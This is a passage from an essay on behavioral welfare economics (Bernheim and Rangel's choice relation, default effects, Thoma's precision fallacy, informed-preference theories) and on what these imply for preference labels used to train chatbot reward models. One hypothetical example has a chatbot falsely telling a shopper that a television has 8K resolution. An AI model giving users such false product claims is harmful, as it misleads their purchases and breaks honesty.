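The lesson with practice did change those valuations. People who took it valued a dollar in 72 days at 78 cents, compared with 70 cents in the control group. Ambuehl and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the gap by the value of the plain sum, and the lesson still performs well. But the adjustment assumes that the lesson did not change what people would choose if they had no biases. That assumption fails if the lesson made anyone care more about the future, and we cannot tell from the valuations alone whether it did.

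The gap can also shrink without much gain in understanding. In the 2014 experiment, it averaged 19.8 cents among people who saw the inspirational material without the rule of 72, significantly less than the control group's 24.4 cents. Most people undervalue the investments at first, so enthusiasm can bring some of them close to the value they would have calculated. A smaller gap is a benefit to them on this measure, but it is weak evidence that they now understand what they are choosing.

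Bernheim raises the same problem about a study of sales taxes by the economists Chetty, Looney and Kroft. They found that shoppers buy less when the shelf price includes the tax than when the store adds it at the register. They assumed that shoppers overlook the tax when it is left off the shelf price, so they treated purchases made with tax-inclusive prices as the better guide to welfare. Bernheim considers the approach legitimate but says that the misunderstanding is "essentially asserted and not proven". The study's survey of people leaving the store found that they knew about the tax. A tax-inclusive price might lead shoppers to dwell on handing money to the government, which could change how they feel about buying without correcting any belief.

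To meet the objection, Chetty, Looney and Kroft would need evidence that shoppers think of the tax only when the shelf price includes it. Bernheim's demand is reasonable, but his work with Ambuehl and Lusardi only partly satisfies it. They too assume that people understand the simple description, and they treat any gap between the two valuations as a sign that people misunderstood the complex description. They have evidence that many participants could not work out compound interest. But although participants who saw the 2014 lesson did much better on the test, the average gap between their valuations was almost as large as the control group's. Either these participants did not apply what they had learned, or something other than ignorance of compounding had caused much of the gap.

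Bernheim's account of a good retirement decision involves an adviser who tries to inform Norman, an imaginary saver, without influencing him. Norman saves nothing when left alone and 10 percent of his income after seeing advertisements of happy retirees on cruise ships, and he doesn't understand his finances in either case. When the adviser explains the consequences without recommending anything, Norman saves 8 percent, and he would choose 10 percent over nothing if those were the only options. Bernheim concludes that the advertisements make Norman better off than leaving him alone, even though they teach him nothing. This conclusion depends on the adviser changing only Norman's understanding, which the 2014 experiment suggests may be hard to arrange.

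### Deciding what people care about

Bernheim concedes that analysts must take a stand on which aspects of experience contribute to a person's well-being. The fruit box example is clear because he stipulates that Norma cares about the fruit. If she wanted a yellow box, her memory lapse might not matter. If shoppers object to paying the government, a shelf price that includes the tax reminds them of something they care about, so it is more than a frame.

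He suggests asking people what they care about, which he thinks is easier than asking how much they care about it. Bernheim and Taubinsky admit that formal methods for this task "remain underdeveloped". Choices cannot reveal what people care about, because an analyst has to know that before describing what they chose.

The difficulty is greatest when people care about the act of choosing. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine that Norma has to divide some money with a friend. She always splits it equally because she doesn't want to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she badly wants someone else to decide and give her all of it. A planner who copied her choices would split the money, which is not what she wants the planner to do. Bernheim usually handles this by assuming that people care about the experience of choosing only insofar as it affects what they choose. He defends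 this as the least problematic way to make choices useful to a planner. That is a good practical reason to make the assumption, but not evidence that it is true of Norma or anyone else.

### Which facts to bring up

Characterization failure is relative to the information a person has, and people have far more information than they can think about at once. Bernheim gives the example of Norma, who has taken her first test in a physics class. She would pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she has passed. She recalls passing 70 percent of her science tests over the previous three years, but she actually passed 90 percent. If she were reminded of the true figure, she would pay $80. At a price of $70, her faulty memory would lead her to reject something worth $10 more to her than it cost.

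Bernheim accepts the $80 valuation provided further questions reveal no other relevant fact that Norma has handled badly. Suppose she has also forgotten that this teacher fails half of every class. A reminder might lower her valuation to $50. An analyst who stopped after the first reminder would then correct her original valuation in the opposite direction from one who continued. The search for relevant facts is at least limited for Norma's security, since most of them bear on whether she passed. It has no such limit when a choice serves several aims. Facts about money, health and friendship could all be relevant to whether someone should move to another city, and mentioning one may make it seem more important than the rest.

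### Sugden's objection

Robert Sugden argued in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage* that Bernheim and Rangel's approach resembles the preference purification he had criticized with Infante and Lecouteux. Bernheim replied in 2021 that the approach needs no inner rational agent, because it counts only errors of fact or logic as mistakes and leaves people's direct judgments alone. Later that year, Sugden accepted that correcting Norma's memory of the fruit boxes may be unobjectionable. But he pointed out that even there the analyst appeals to reasoning that Norma did not carry out, and he thought this becomes a serious problem in the compound-interest experiment.

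An investment firm can tell customers what an investment will be worth or what rate of return it earns. Sugden compares the two descriptions to two languages, with the rules of compound interest used to translate between them. Someone who cannot translate may still speak both languages, so failing a test on compounding doesn't show that her choices in one of them are wrong. Bernheim had defended the experiment as assuming only that Norma cares about the sizes of the immediate and delayed payments. Sugden replied that one could equally say she cares only about the rate of return.

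Bernheim had also suggested a way to test whether the two descriptions are equally useful to Norma. Someone who knows only the interest rate might pay to learn the final payment, while someone who knows the final payment might pay nothing to learn the rate. If people behaved like this, it would support Bernheim's side of the argument about these assets. The behavior would also be reasonable, since Norma can spend only the $24 payment, not the daily rate of 6 percent.

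Sugden's doubts about how people reason are harder to answer. He thinks it implausible that someone untrained in finance first works out the future payment and then decides how much to discount it. If Norma does not reason in these two stages, she may have no belief about the payment that a lesson could correct, and a test of her mathematics reveals little about how she chose. The 2014 experiment gives him some support, since people who received only the substance of the lesson learned much about compounding but still valued the investments much as before. The experiment doesn't show that the untaught participants understood what the investments would pay.

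Sugden claims more broadly that context-dependence "goes all the way down". He thinks people's choices vary with context because their thoughts about the facts, and about what matters in life, vary too. Correcting their factual mistakes would then leave many conflicts between their choices in place. Bernheim largely agrees, since he thinks people may weigh the parts of their experience differently in different settings. If two choices conflict and neither rests on a misunderstanding, his framework keeps both. Thoma argues that this framework survives Sugden's criticism, provided analysts begin from what currently matters to the person. Sugden answers that what matters to a person may change from moment to moment as readily as her preferences among goods.

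If he is right, a single conversation may change both a person's beliefs and her priorities. An analyst could still correct someone who thinks a box of pears contains bananas. But when learning a fact also changes a person's priorities, the analyst needs some way to separate that change from the change in her beliefs before calling her first choice a mistake.

### The television and the novel again

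The television shopper believes that a set has 8K resolution because a chatbot falsely said so. On a strict reading of Bernheim's definition, this is not characterization failure, because her belief fits the information she had. Trusting her label for that reason would be perverse, so a developer should extend the test to false information about the options as well as information that the person forgot or misread.

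With that extension, the shopper's first label fails the test. A developer can ask her whether the set has 8K, compare her answer with the specification sheet, and see that she prefers the honest reply once she knows the truth. To check that a general distrust of the chatbot didn't cause the change, the developer can also show her the specifications of several sets without any chatbot and ask which she would buy. This serves as asset B, since she can see what she would get without relying on the false claim. The developer still has to assume that she cares about 8K.

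Before Ana read the article about agents and switched to the critical reply, the developer should have asked her how likely she thought an agent was to accept the book. An answer of one in two would probably have been far too hopeful. If she had said the chance was tiny, her switch would need another explanation.

Even if Ana's estimate was false, correcting it might not have caused the switch. The developer could ask Ana to choose between encouraging and critical replies about something unrelated, such as her plan to run a marathon. If she had come to prefer criticism there too, the article had probably changed her mood as well as her estimate. If she had not, she might still have switched because spending an hour reading about publication made her care more about it.

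It would be better to describe where each reply leads and let Ana choose between the outcomes, as Norman can choose an asset that plainly pays $24, but a year of Ana's life cannot be stated as a single sum. One accurate description might focus on her refusals from agents and another on the friends she made during that time. Bernheim trusts Norma's choice between open boxes on the assumption that she knows what apples and pears are like to eat, but Ana has never spent months revising a novel or worked at a small press. If she had believed that agents accept most first novels, the developer would have good reason to set aside her preference for encouragement. Her later preference for criticism would still need separate support, because she might be as wrong about a year of revision as she had been about agents.

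## Ranking options when choices conflict across frames

Suppose Norman knows exactly what he would get with either lunch, but still orders the salad at 1 p.m. and the sandwich at 4 p.m. Bernheim and Rangel would keep both choices as evidence, so they need a way to rank options that allows for conflicting choices.

### The unambiguous choice relation

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a choice situation by the available options and the frame. It counts x as better than y, written x P* y, if and only if the person is never willing to choose y in any situation in the welfare-relevant domain, G, where both are available. Norman has chosen each lunch when the other was available, so P* ranks neither above the other.

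The relation often yields a range instead of a single value. Bernheim gives the example of someone who would sell an object for as little as $3 in some frames but would hold out for $5 in others. She refuses $2 and accepts $6 in every frame, so the object is better for her than $2 and worse for her than $6. Whether she accepts $4 depends on the frame, so P* does not rank the object against $4. Bernheim concludes that owning the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. Averaging her answers to get $4 would treat them as imprecise readings of one true value, which her choices don't establish.

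To apply P*, the analyst has to separate frames from options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would stay the same if a planner made the choice instead. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so color belongs to the option. The hour when Norman orders describes his act of choosing, so it belongs to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to make the separation differently, and P* then gives different rankings.

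P* cannot rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x, and the person had to choose from all three. Whichever she chose, an option ranked above it would be available, but P* ranks one option above another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. This proof requires G to include a choice from all three options, which Bernheim and Rangel assume. However, P* can leave surprising gaps. In one of their examples, a person picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. P* ranks a above b and b above c, but it does not rank a against c, because the person has chosen each of them when the other was available.

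Bernheim proves that P* is the only relation that meets three requirements. The relation must contain no cycles, and it must rank x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available. If the person chooses an option in a trusted situation, the relation must not rank anything else available there above that option. This third requirement is reasonable only if the analyst has removed the mistaken choices, and Bernheim asks analysts to remove the mistakes they can identify. A mistake that nobody has identified stays in G, and P* then cannot rank any alternative that was available above the option chosen by mistake. The theorem therefore supports P* as a summary of the choices an analyst trusts, but it does not show that the analyst was right to trust them.

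### Adding and deleting frames

An analyst ranks x above y if G contains no case in which the person chose y when x was available. A new frame can add such a case but can't erase one, so adding frames can remove rankings but not create them, and the reverse holds for deleting frames. This requires that the person still face every set of options in at least one trusted frame. Otherwise, y might count as "never chosen" only because the person had no opportunity to choose it.

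If the owner of the object would sell it for $2 in some newly discovered frame, the range widens from $3–$5 to $2–$5. If the analyst deletes every frame in which she would sell for less than $4, the range narrows to $4–$5. The analyst may have learned nothing new about her, even though the narrower range looks like a better measurement.

Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, notes that P* often ranks few options and ranks fewer as observations accumulate. An analyst who has seen someone choose consistently in a single frame can rank every option, but may lose most of those rankings after seeing the same person choose in ten frames. A complete ranking may therefore reflect how few frames the analyst has observed.

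Bernheim and Rangel offer a partial answer. They prove that as the conflicts between a person's choices shrink, the conclusions of their method converge on those of standard welfare economics, so minor framing effects change the conclusions little. Where the conflicts are large, they recommend excluding frames for stated reasons, chiefly characterization failure, and checking how the conclusions change if a doubtful frame is kept.

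They are wary of some other reasons for deleting frames. One is that a person usually chooses x over y and rarely y over x. This requires a way of counting frames, but an analyst can create as many as she likes by varying trivial details. The rare frame may also be the one in which the person understands the options best. Another idea is to ask the person which of her conflicting choices to trust. Her answer is another choice, made in its own frame, and adding it to G can only remove rankings. It would help only if the analyst gave it priority over her earlier choices. Asking her to confirm that priority would produce yet another choice, and the analyst would have to decide whether to prioritize that one too.

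### Three frames and a cycle

Suppose a person ranks three options consistently within each of three frames. From best to worst, she ranks them x, y, z in frame 1, y, z, x in frame 2, and z, x, y in frame 3. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, in cases like this, P* ranks one option above another exactly when the person ranks it higher in every trusted frame.

| Frame deleted | Rankings that remain | What P* ranks |
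|---|---|---|
| None | x, y, z; y, z, x; z, x, y | Nothing |
| Frame 3 | x, y, z; y, z, x | y above z |
| Frame 1 | y, z, x; z, x, y | z above x |
| Frame 2 | x, y, z; z, x, y | x above y |

With all three frames, any ranking of two options conflicts with at least one frame. Deleting any one frame leaves two that agree about only one pair, so the label depends on which frame the analyst thinks is biased. An analyst who deletes frame 3 as biased will record that y is better than z, one who deletes frame 1 will record that z is better than x, and one who deletes frame 2 will record that x is better than y.

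Together the three possible labels form a cycle, with x better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. Each analyst's own ranking contains no cycle, so checking it for consistency would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to compare the three labels to find it.

Taking a majority of the frames would not resolve the conflict. The person prefers x to y in frames 1 and 3, y to z in frames 1 and 2, and z to x in frames 2 and 3, so the majority verdicts form the same cycle. Training a reward model on equal numbers of the three labels would not resolve it either, because the model has to give each option one score, and no three scores can put x above y, y above z and z above x. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the model would rate all three options as equally good, although the person never ranked any two as equal.

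Real frames are rarely so evenly balanced, and a person's choices in different frames often agree about many options. The example shows only that the rankings alone may give no reason to delete one frame instead of another, though other evidence might. If the person misread the description of z in frame 3, the analyst has good reason to delete that frame and record y as better than z.

### Learning from people who resist the frame

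P* requires an analyst to know what the same person would choose in several frames, but most records show each person in only one. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to learn something from such records by comparing groups.

Suppose 80 percent of people take option x when it is the default, and 40 percent take it when the alternative is the default. Assume nobody takes x only when it is not the default. The 40 percent who take x when it is not the default would then also take it when it is. The 20 percent who turn down x when it is the default would never take it. The remaining 40 percent take whichever option is the default. Of the 60 percent who choose consistently, two thirds favor x.

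This calculation relies on three further assumptions. The two groups must be alike, which random assignment would ensure. The default must not affect which option people prefer to end up with. And people who choose the same option under both defaults must prefer it. Goldin and Reck point out that the last assumption fails when a bias operates in every frame. If people turn down a pension under both defaults because they give too little weight to the future, their consistency is no evidence that they are better off without it. Likewise, a developer's raters might choose the same reply whether it appears on the left or the right of the screen because it flatters them.

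If some people do take x only when it is not the default, the two-thirds figure is a minimum. Suppose they make up 10 percent of the population. They belong to both the 40 percent who take x when it is not the default and the 20 percent who turn it down when it is. Removing them from both groups leaves 30 percent who always take x and 10 percent who never do, so three quarters of consistent choosers favor x.

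To extend the two-thirds figure to the 40 percent who follow the default, the analyst must assume that following the default is unrelated to which option people prefer. Goldin and Reck call this assumption "consistency independence". It implies that two thirds of the whole population prefer x. Without the assumption, the share could be anywhere from 40 percent, if everyone who follows the default prefers the alternative, to 80 percent, if they all prefer x, so the analyst can't tell whether x is better for most people.

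Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. The share who enrolled rose from 49.1 percent to 85.9 percent. On the assumptions above, 49.1 percent would enroll under either policy and 14.1 percent under neither, so 77.7 percent of consistent choosers favored enrolling. But when Goldin and Reck divided employees by pay, age, sex and race, the groups with more consistent choosers also tended to favor enrollment more. This is evidence against consistency independence, because it suggests that employees who followed the default were less keen on the pension than the others.

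After adjusting for those four characteristics, Goldin and Reck estimated that about 71 percent of the employees who followed the default, and 75 percent of all employees, preferred to enroll. Using a model in which people override a default only when enough is at stake, they estimated about 56 and 69 percent. Both approaches imply that most employees preferred to enroll, but the estimate for those who followed the default depends heavily on why the analyst assumes they followed it.

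They also suggest making the default easier to resist, for instance by giving people more time, and seeing what the newly consistent choosers prefer. In their invented example, customers choose whether to let a company use their data. The change raises the share of customers who choose consistently from 75 to 95 percent, but the share who consistently give permission rises only from 40 to 45 percent. Of the 20 percent who became consistent, only a quarter give permission, compared with just over half of those who were consistent before, so the original consistent choosers were a poor guide to the others.

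These results describe shares of a population, whereas a welfare label applies to one person. In the example with option x, someone who took x when it was not the default is a consistent chooser, so under Goldin and Reck's assumptions a label that records x as better for her is correct. Of the 80 percent who took x when it was the default, half would have taken the alternative if that had been the default. For any one of them, the analyst can't tell whether the choice reflects a preference or only the effect of the default.

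### Modeling the distortion

Another approach is to explain how frames distort choices, then work backward to the undistorted ranking. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has one underlying ranking and that some mental process makes her display different rankings in different circumstances. They apply this to two processes: settling for an option that is good enough, and making small errors when assessing options.

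A good model can correct errors that P* would preserve. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel 2025) describes Manzini and Mariotti's work on people who sort options into categories, discard some categories, and pick the best of what is left. Someone who skips the salad section of every menu never considers a salad she would like more than any other dish. She always orders something else, so P* ranks that dish above the salad, but an analyst who knew how she reads menus would not.

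It is hard to know which model is right. In Patel's model, everyone values a product equally, but each person considers it only if its price is below a personal threshold. Suppose everyone takes the product when it is free, nobody buys it at $10, and the share of buyers falls steadily in between. Patel's model can produce this pattern if the product is worth $10 to everyone and people's thresholds differ. The pattern could also arise if people consider the product at any price but value it at different amounts between $0 and $10.

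If the price rises from $4 to $6, a fifth of the population stops buying under both models. If people differ in their valuations, those who stop valued the product at between $4 and $6, so they lose $1 each on average. If people differ only in their thresholds, those who stop each give up something worth $10 that used to cost $4, so they lose $6 each. People who continue to buy lose $2 each under both models. Patel proves more generally that both kinds of model can fit the same data while the attention model implies larger losses from a price increase. To choose between the models, an analyst would need evidence about what people notice.

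Models of distortion also work only if there is an undistorted ranking to recover. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* warns that people may choose systematically by following a procedure, without having any coherent aims. A model that assumes an underlying ranking will still attribute one to them.

### The precision fallacy

Bernheim says that the options P* leaves unranked reflect the limits of our knowledge, and he advises analysts to look for more evidence about which choices to trust. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that there may sometimes be nothing further to find.

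Thoma grants for the sake of argument that rational people have precise preferences, meaning that they can compare any two options, their rankings contain no cycles, and they don't change their minds because of irrelevant features of the context. From this, many economists who study inconsistent choosers infer that a precise ranking is the right measure of those choosers' welfare. Thoma calls this inference the precision fallacy. A requirement to have some precise ranking doesn't determine which one, just as a rule that every committee must have a chair doesn't determine who the chair is before the committee has voted.

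Her examples concern someone choosing between two flats with the same rent. Flat A is small, tastefully fitted and close to work, but far from nature. Flat B is large, tacky and far from work, but close to nature. The renter might choose A after an annoying commute, and B in an estate agent's office decorated with pictures of nature. The renter cares about size, commuting, nature and taste, but she may never have settled how much of one she would give up for another. If so, neither choice is a mistake, and neither flat is better for her by her own standards.

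Preferences among three other flats can form a cycle. Flat C is small, with a medium commute, and close to nature. Flat D is medium-sized, with a short commute, and far from nature. Flat E is large, with a long commute, and a medium distance from nature. A renter who counts advantages will prefer D to C because it is larger and closer to work, E to D because it is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because it is closer to both work and nature. The flats match the earlier example, with E as x, D as y and C as z. Ranking them by size gives E, D, C; by commute, D, C, E; and by closeness to nature, C, E, D. To be consistent, the renter has to give up at least one of her three preferences, but her desires may not determine which.

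A desire can itself be vague. Suppose a renter wants a tasteful flat and replaces the fittings in her tacky one, one at a time. No single replacement makes the flat tasteful, although all of them together do, so she may be indifferent at every step and still prefer the last version to the first. To be consistent, she must draw a line somewhere, but her desire doesn't determine where. Thoma thinks attitudes to risk can be unsettled in the same way. When someone's answers to the Allais problem conflict, as Savage's did, there may be no fact about which change would be truer to their attitudes.

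Thoma, like Infante and colleagues, finds it implausible that an inner rational agent with a precise ranking lies behind the renter's wavering choices. She accepts that a precise measure would be appropriate if one did. Economists who infer that such an agent exists because people ought to be consistent are committing the fallacy again.

A more modest reply is that the analyst hasn't discovered enough about the renter, which will sometimes be true. Thoma doesn't claim that all inconsistent choices come from unsettled desires, and a renter who switched to B because she misread the length of the commute has made an ordinary mistake. But the renter's wavering between A and B doesn't by itself show whether her desires are unsettled or she has made a mistake that nobody has noticed. P* leaves A and B unranked in both cases, which is the right result if her desires are unsettled and a sensible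 precaution if they are not.

The analyst could also ask the renter to make up her mind. Thoma considers this impractical on a large scale, and even for one person it may not show which option is better. If the renter reflects and comes to care more about space, then B may have become better for her. But she may just pick B to stop dithering, while her desires remain as unsettled as before. Her decision would then be no evidence that B is better for her, just as an arbitrary ranking chosen by SuperReasoner would not be.

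Finally, an analyst could settle the question by appealing to something other than the person's attitudes, such as her health. Thoma doesn't rule this out, but she says the analyst would then be measuring something else and should admit it. She suspects some economists do this without saying so when they assume shoppers really prefer the healthier snack. Her argument applies to welfare understood as what people want or judge desirable for themselves. A hedonist could still hold that one flat would give the renter more pleasure, and that a label could be right or wrong about that.

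If Thoma is right about a particular person, no method of correction can certify a label that ranks A above B, or B above A, by that person's own standards, because there is no fact for either label to match. Trying to correct the renter's wavering could therefore harm her, for example by pressing her to stick with one flat when changing her mind had no downside for her.

### Equal or unranked

Two options can be unranked without being equally good, so recording an unranked pair as a tie can be a mistake. The person who values an object at between $3 and $5 would accept either $4 or $4.10 for it in some frames and refuse either sum in others, so P* does not rank the object against either sum. If unranked options were always equally good, both sums would be exactly as good as the object, which is impossible because $4.10 is better for her than $4.

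Thoma uses the same idea to distinguish indifference from unsettled desires. If the renter were indifferent between flats C and D, a slightly larger version of D would be better than C. If her desires are unsettled, that version may have to be much larger before it is clearly better than C, and there may be no exact size at which this happens.

A training label cannot express the difference. Suppose a developer collects many comparisons of Ana's two replies, the encouraging reply E and the critical reply F, and half favor each. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives E and F equal scores. The developer next makes a small improvement to F by adding a note about a repeated paragraph in the third chapter, and 73 percent of comparisons favor the new reply, F+, over F. F+ therefore scores one point more than F, and also one point more than E, so the formula predicts that 73 percent of comparisons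 will favor F+ over E.

That prediction makes sense if E and F are equally good for Ana, because a small improvement should then break the tie. But if she has never settled how much encouragement matters to her compared with criticism, a note about a repeated paragraph won't settle it, and F+ can be better than F without being better than E. The developer could just as easily have made a small improvement to E instead, and the reward model would then have scored encouragement higher. A chatbot trained on these scores might encourage or criticize Ana because of a trivial difference in polish.

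The developer can test the prediction by collecting comparisons of F+ and E. If they still divide evenly, equal scores for E and F described the comparisons poorly. This would not prove that E and F are incomparable for Ana, because one could still be better for her. Half of the raters might firmly prefer encouragement and the other half criticism, in which case the note would change few minds even though every rater had a clear ranking. The developer could avoid this problem by asking only Ana, several times and in different frames, but her answers might divide evenly because of a mistake that affected her in half of the frames. E might also be much better for her than F for reasons nobody had discovered, and then F+ would still be worse than E.

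A developer who wanted to record incomparability could let raters mark a pair of replies as unranked and could give each reply more than one score. Suppose E scores 3 for encouragement and 1 for criticism, F scores 1 and 3, and F+ scores 2 and 4. If one reply is better than another only when both its scores are higher, F+ is better than F, and E is not ranked against either. Thoma notes that some philosophers similarly represent unsettled attitudes with a family of rankings that may disagree.

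The chatbot still has to reply to Ana. It could offer her both replies, or send one without the developer treating that choice as evidence that the reply was better for her. A developer who keeps a single score could leave the pair out of the training data, which would at least avoid a false label. But the reward model, trained on other pairs, would still score both replies, and one would almost certainly score higher.

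## More information and hindsight as tests of a label

A developer who cannot rank Ana's two replies from her existing choices could turn to a judge who knows more, such as Ana with better information, an expert on publishing, or Ana a year later. Each would probably understand the replies' consequences better than Ana did when she first read them, but the developer still needs a reason to treat that judge's verdict as correct.

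### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers supply that reason by defining a person's good in terms of information. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach to John Stuart Mill. On Mill's test, if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, setting morality aside, that option does more for her well-being. The modern version, the full-information account, holds that a person's good is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including what each option would be like to live with. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but wouldn't benefit from doing so, because, unknown to her, they are incompatible. Conversely, someone who has never tried pineapple may have no desire for it and still benefit from eating it, because he would love the taste.

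In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for finding a person's rational desires. They are the desires she would have after repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts.

Peter Railton later identified a person's good with what her informed self would want her actual self to want or pursue, rather than what that informed self would want for herself. An Ana who knew everything about her novel would already know that the opening is slow, so she would have no use for Reply F, the critical one, but she might still want the actual Ana to read it.

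### Which facts, and how vividly

Brandt counted only the facts available in the person's own time. According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong essay, the philosopher Don Loeb objected that this implausibly makes a person's good depend on the science of the day. On Brandt's view, smoking would have been no worse for someone in 1800 than doctors then believed. But if all facts count, including undiscovered ones, no actual rater can meet the standard.

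Other philosophers set a less demanding standard. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required an accurate imagination. In Sobel's own view, the relevant facts are those that show a person what an option would be like for her, including how it would feel. This excludes much trivia, such as the number of commas in Ana's manuscript, but includes how it would feel to open a rejection from an agent.

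Feelings are hard to convey in the right proportion. A developer could tell Ana that one agent rejected 18 of 19 query letters, or could have her read 18 refusals addressed to her. Reading the refusals would give her a better idea of what sending out a novel is like, but it might also make them seem more important than the friends she would make along the way. The developer could try to present the friendships just as vividly, but would still have to decide how much space to give each. That is close to deciding how much each should matter to Ana, which is what her label was supposed to show.

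### One judge for two lives

The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a single person may be unable to know what two lives would be like, and Norlin (1995) explains her argument in a review. Someone can taste licorice and peach ice cream and remain much the same person, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. She would normally have to be a certain kind of person already to appreciate either life fully. To appreciate both, she would have to change so completely from one life to the other that she would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

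Rosati also argued that the informed judge may not share the actual person's concerns. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how this affects them, and that empathy might lead her to advise the actual woman to stop. If the actual woman has no empathy, she may see no reason to follow the advice, just as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order what a chocolate lover would.

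Sobel raised a related problem in 1994. A judge cannot learn what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like by having them one after another, because only one would be first. Gwern's essay distinguishes two ways around the problem. A "serial" judge lives each life in turn and remembers the earlier ones, but those memories change the later lives. An "amnesia" judge forgets each life before starting the next, but may reach different verdicts at different times.

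Gwern replies that a judge need not be infallible, since any method of making moral decisions can go wrong. This is fair if the judge's verdict is only evidence of what is good for the person. It is harder to accept on the full-information account, where the verdict is supposed to make one life better than the other and so could not be wrong. A commenter on the essay suggests instead that two lives are incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person would choose one and some the other. That agrees with Thoma's view that some choices have no single right answer, but it would leave the developer without a label.

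Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove such a judge impossible, and that her arguments apply only to accounts that require people to know everything about their options. An account that required people to know only what they are capable of knowing could escape those arguments. Ana could certainly learn more about revision and rejection without becoming someone else. It is less clear whether she could learn enough to compare the two years, because she would learn to love editing in only one of them.

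### Why the informed verdict should count

Even if a fully informed Ana could exist, someone could still ask why her preferences should settle anything for the actual Ana. David Enoch raised this question in a 2005 article, *Why Idealize?*, using the example of a watch. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the correct time were whatever a watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would be as correct as any other. Enoch argued that the same applies to desires. Information can help people detect what is good for them only if something other than their desires makes it good. If their desires make it good, there is no obvious reason to prefer the informed ones.

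Sobel replies that an uninformed desire is, in a sense, not for the option as it really is. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines. People who think that our desires determine our good should therefore favor desires that respond to what the options are really like, and they can do this without first deciding which options are good. Sobel compares this to a careful ice cream taste test. The tasters might cleanse their palates between samples and arrive equally hungry, and the organizers might not know which flavor is which. We can see that these precautions make sense without knowing which flavor will win. Enoch rejects this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

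Sobel's reply works well for ice cream, and it even helps with Norman's conflicting lunch orders. An accurate forecast would tell Norman how the salad and the sandwich would taste when he eats, so the best time to ask him is when he is about as hungry as he will be then. There is no equivalent time to ask Ana, because her tastes next year depend on which reply she follows. A developer who wanted to test her with the tastes she will have when she lives with the result would have to choose the result first.

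The dispute affects what a developer would have to show. If Sobel is right, the developer would only have to show that the rater understood both options fully and accurately, because nothing further could make the label wrong. If Enoch is right, information improves a label only by making it a more reliable guide to what is good for the person, and the developer would need independent evidence of what is good for them to know that the label had improved. Real raters fall well short of full information, so on either view a developer has to argue that what the raters don't know would not change their minds.

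### Fumagalli's defense of informed preferences

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, tries to keep the attractive part of the full-information account without the impossible judge. He distinguishes three theories, on which well-being consists in satisfying a person's actual preferences, her ideal preferences or her informed preferences. Ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Informed preferences are those she can form from accurate information and careful judgment. Fumagalli defends the informed-preference theory and gives up the other two. He holds that information and consistency come in degrees, and that how much of each a preference needs can reasonably vary with the person and the choice.

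This avoids the objections of Rosati, Loeb and the younger Sobel, which concern a judge who knows everything. Like Beck and Bernheim, Fumagalli denies that his approach needs a rational agent hidden inside the person. He answers the objection that analysts can't work out people's informed preferences by arguing that people's choices seldom conflict widely enough to make this impossible. He cites experiments in which people whose preferences ran in a circle were willing to revise them once they noticed. Analysts can also combine choices with other evidence, such as eye-tracking and factual quizzes. Where conflicts remain, they can report a range of values.

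Fumagalli also has a good answer to economists and philosophers who treat informed preferences only as evidence of welfare. On their view, preferences are good evidence when people seek to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. Fumagalli points out that it is hard to tell whether people are good judges of their own welfare without some theory of what welfare is, so refusing to choose a theory does not avoid the problem.

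Fumagalli's case is weaker where he claims that well-informed, consistent preferences tend to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than ill-informed ones. In the clearest supporting examples, misinformed people fail to achieve their own goals, or people with circular preferences accept trades certain to leave them worse off. But Ana's facts may change her goals. Fumagalli concedes that reconstructing informed preferences typically depends on assumptions about welfare, though he attributes this to the concept of welfare and not to his theory in particular.

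If information comes in degrees, it is also unclear again when to stop adding it, as it was when Norma valued her security at $80 after one reminder and $50 after another. Fumagalli can say that the $50 label is more informed than the $80 one, but a developer holding the $80 label would not know that another fact would change it. His argument gives economists good reason to prefer informed labels in general, but no way to decide which is correct when two informed labels disagree.

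### What pharmacists buy for headaches

Informing every user would be slow, so developers and economists often consult people who are already informed. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) studied what experts choose for themselves. American stores sell their own headache remedies, usually for less than national brands with the same active ingredients. The average shopper chose the national brand 26 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for pharmacists. Chefs also bought fewer national brands of pantry staples such as salt and sugar, but the difference was smaller. National brands' share of purchases was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people who were not chefs.

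If other shoppers would buy like pharmacists once they knew what pharmacists know, about two thirds of national-brand purchases (17 of every 26) would disappear. What pharmacists buy is much better evidence than what they say other people ought to buy, because they are spending their own money on their own headaches. But the calculation relies on the assumption that pharmacists and other shoppers want the same things from a headache remedy and differ only in what they know. Comparing people of similar income and education makes this assumption more plausible but doesn't establish it.

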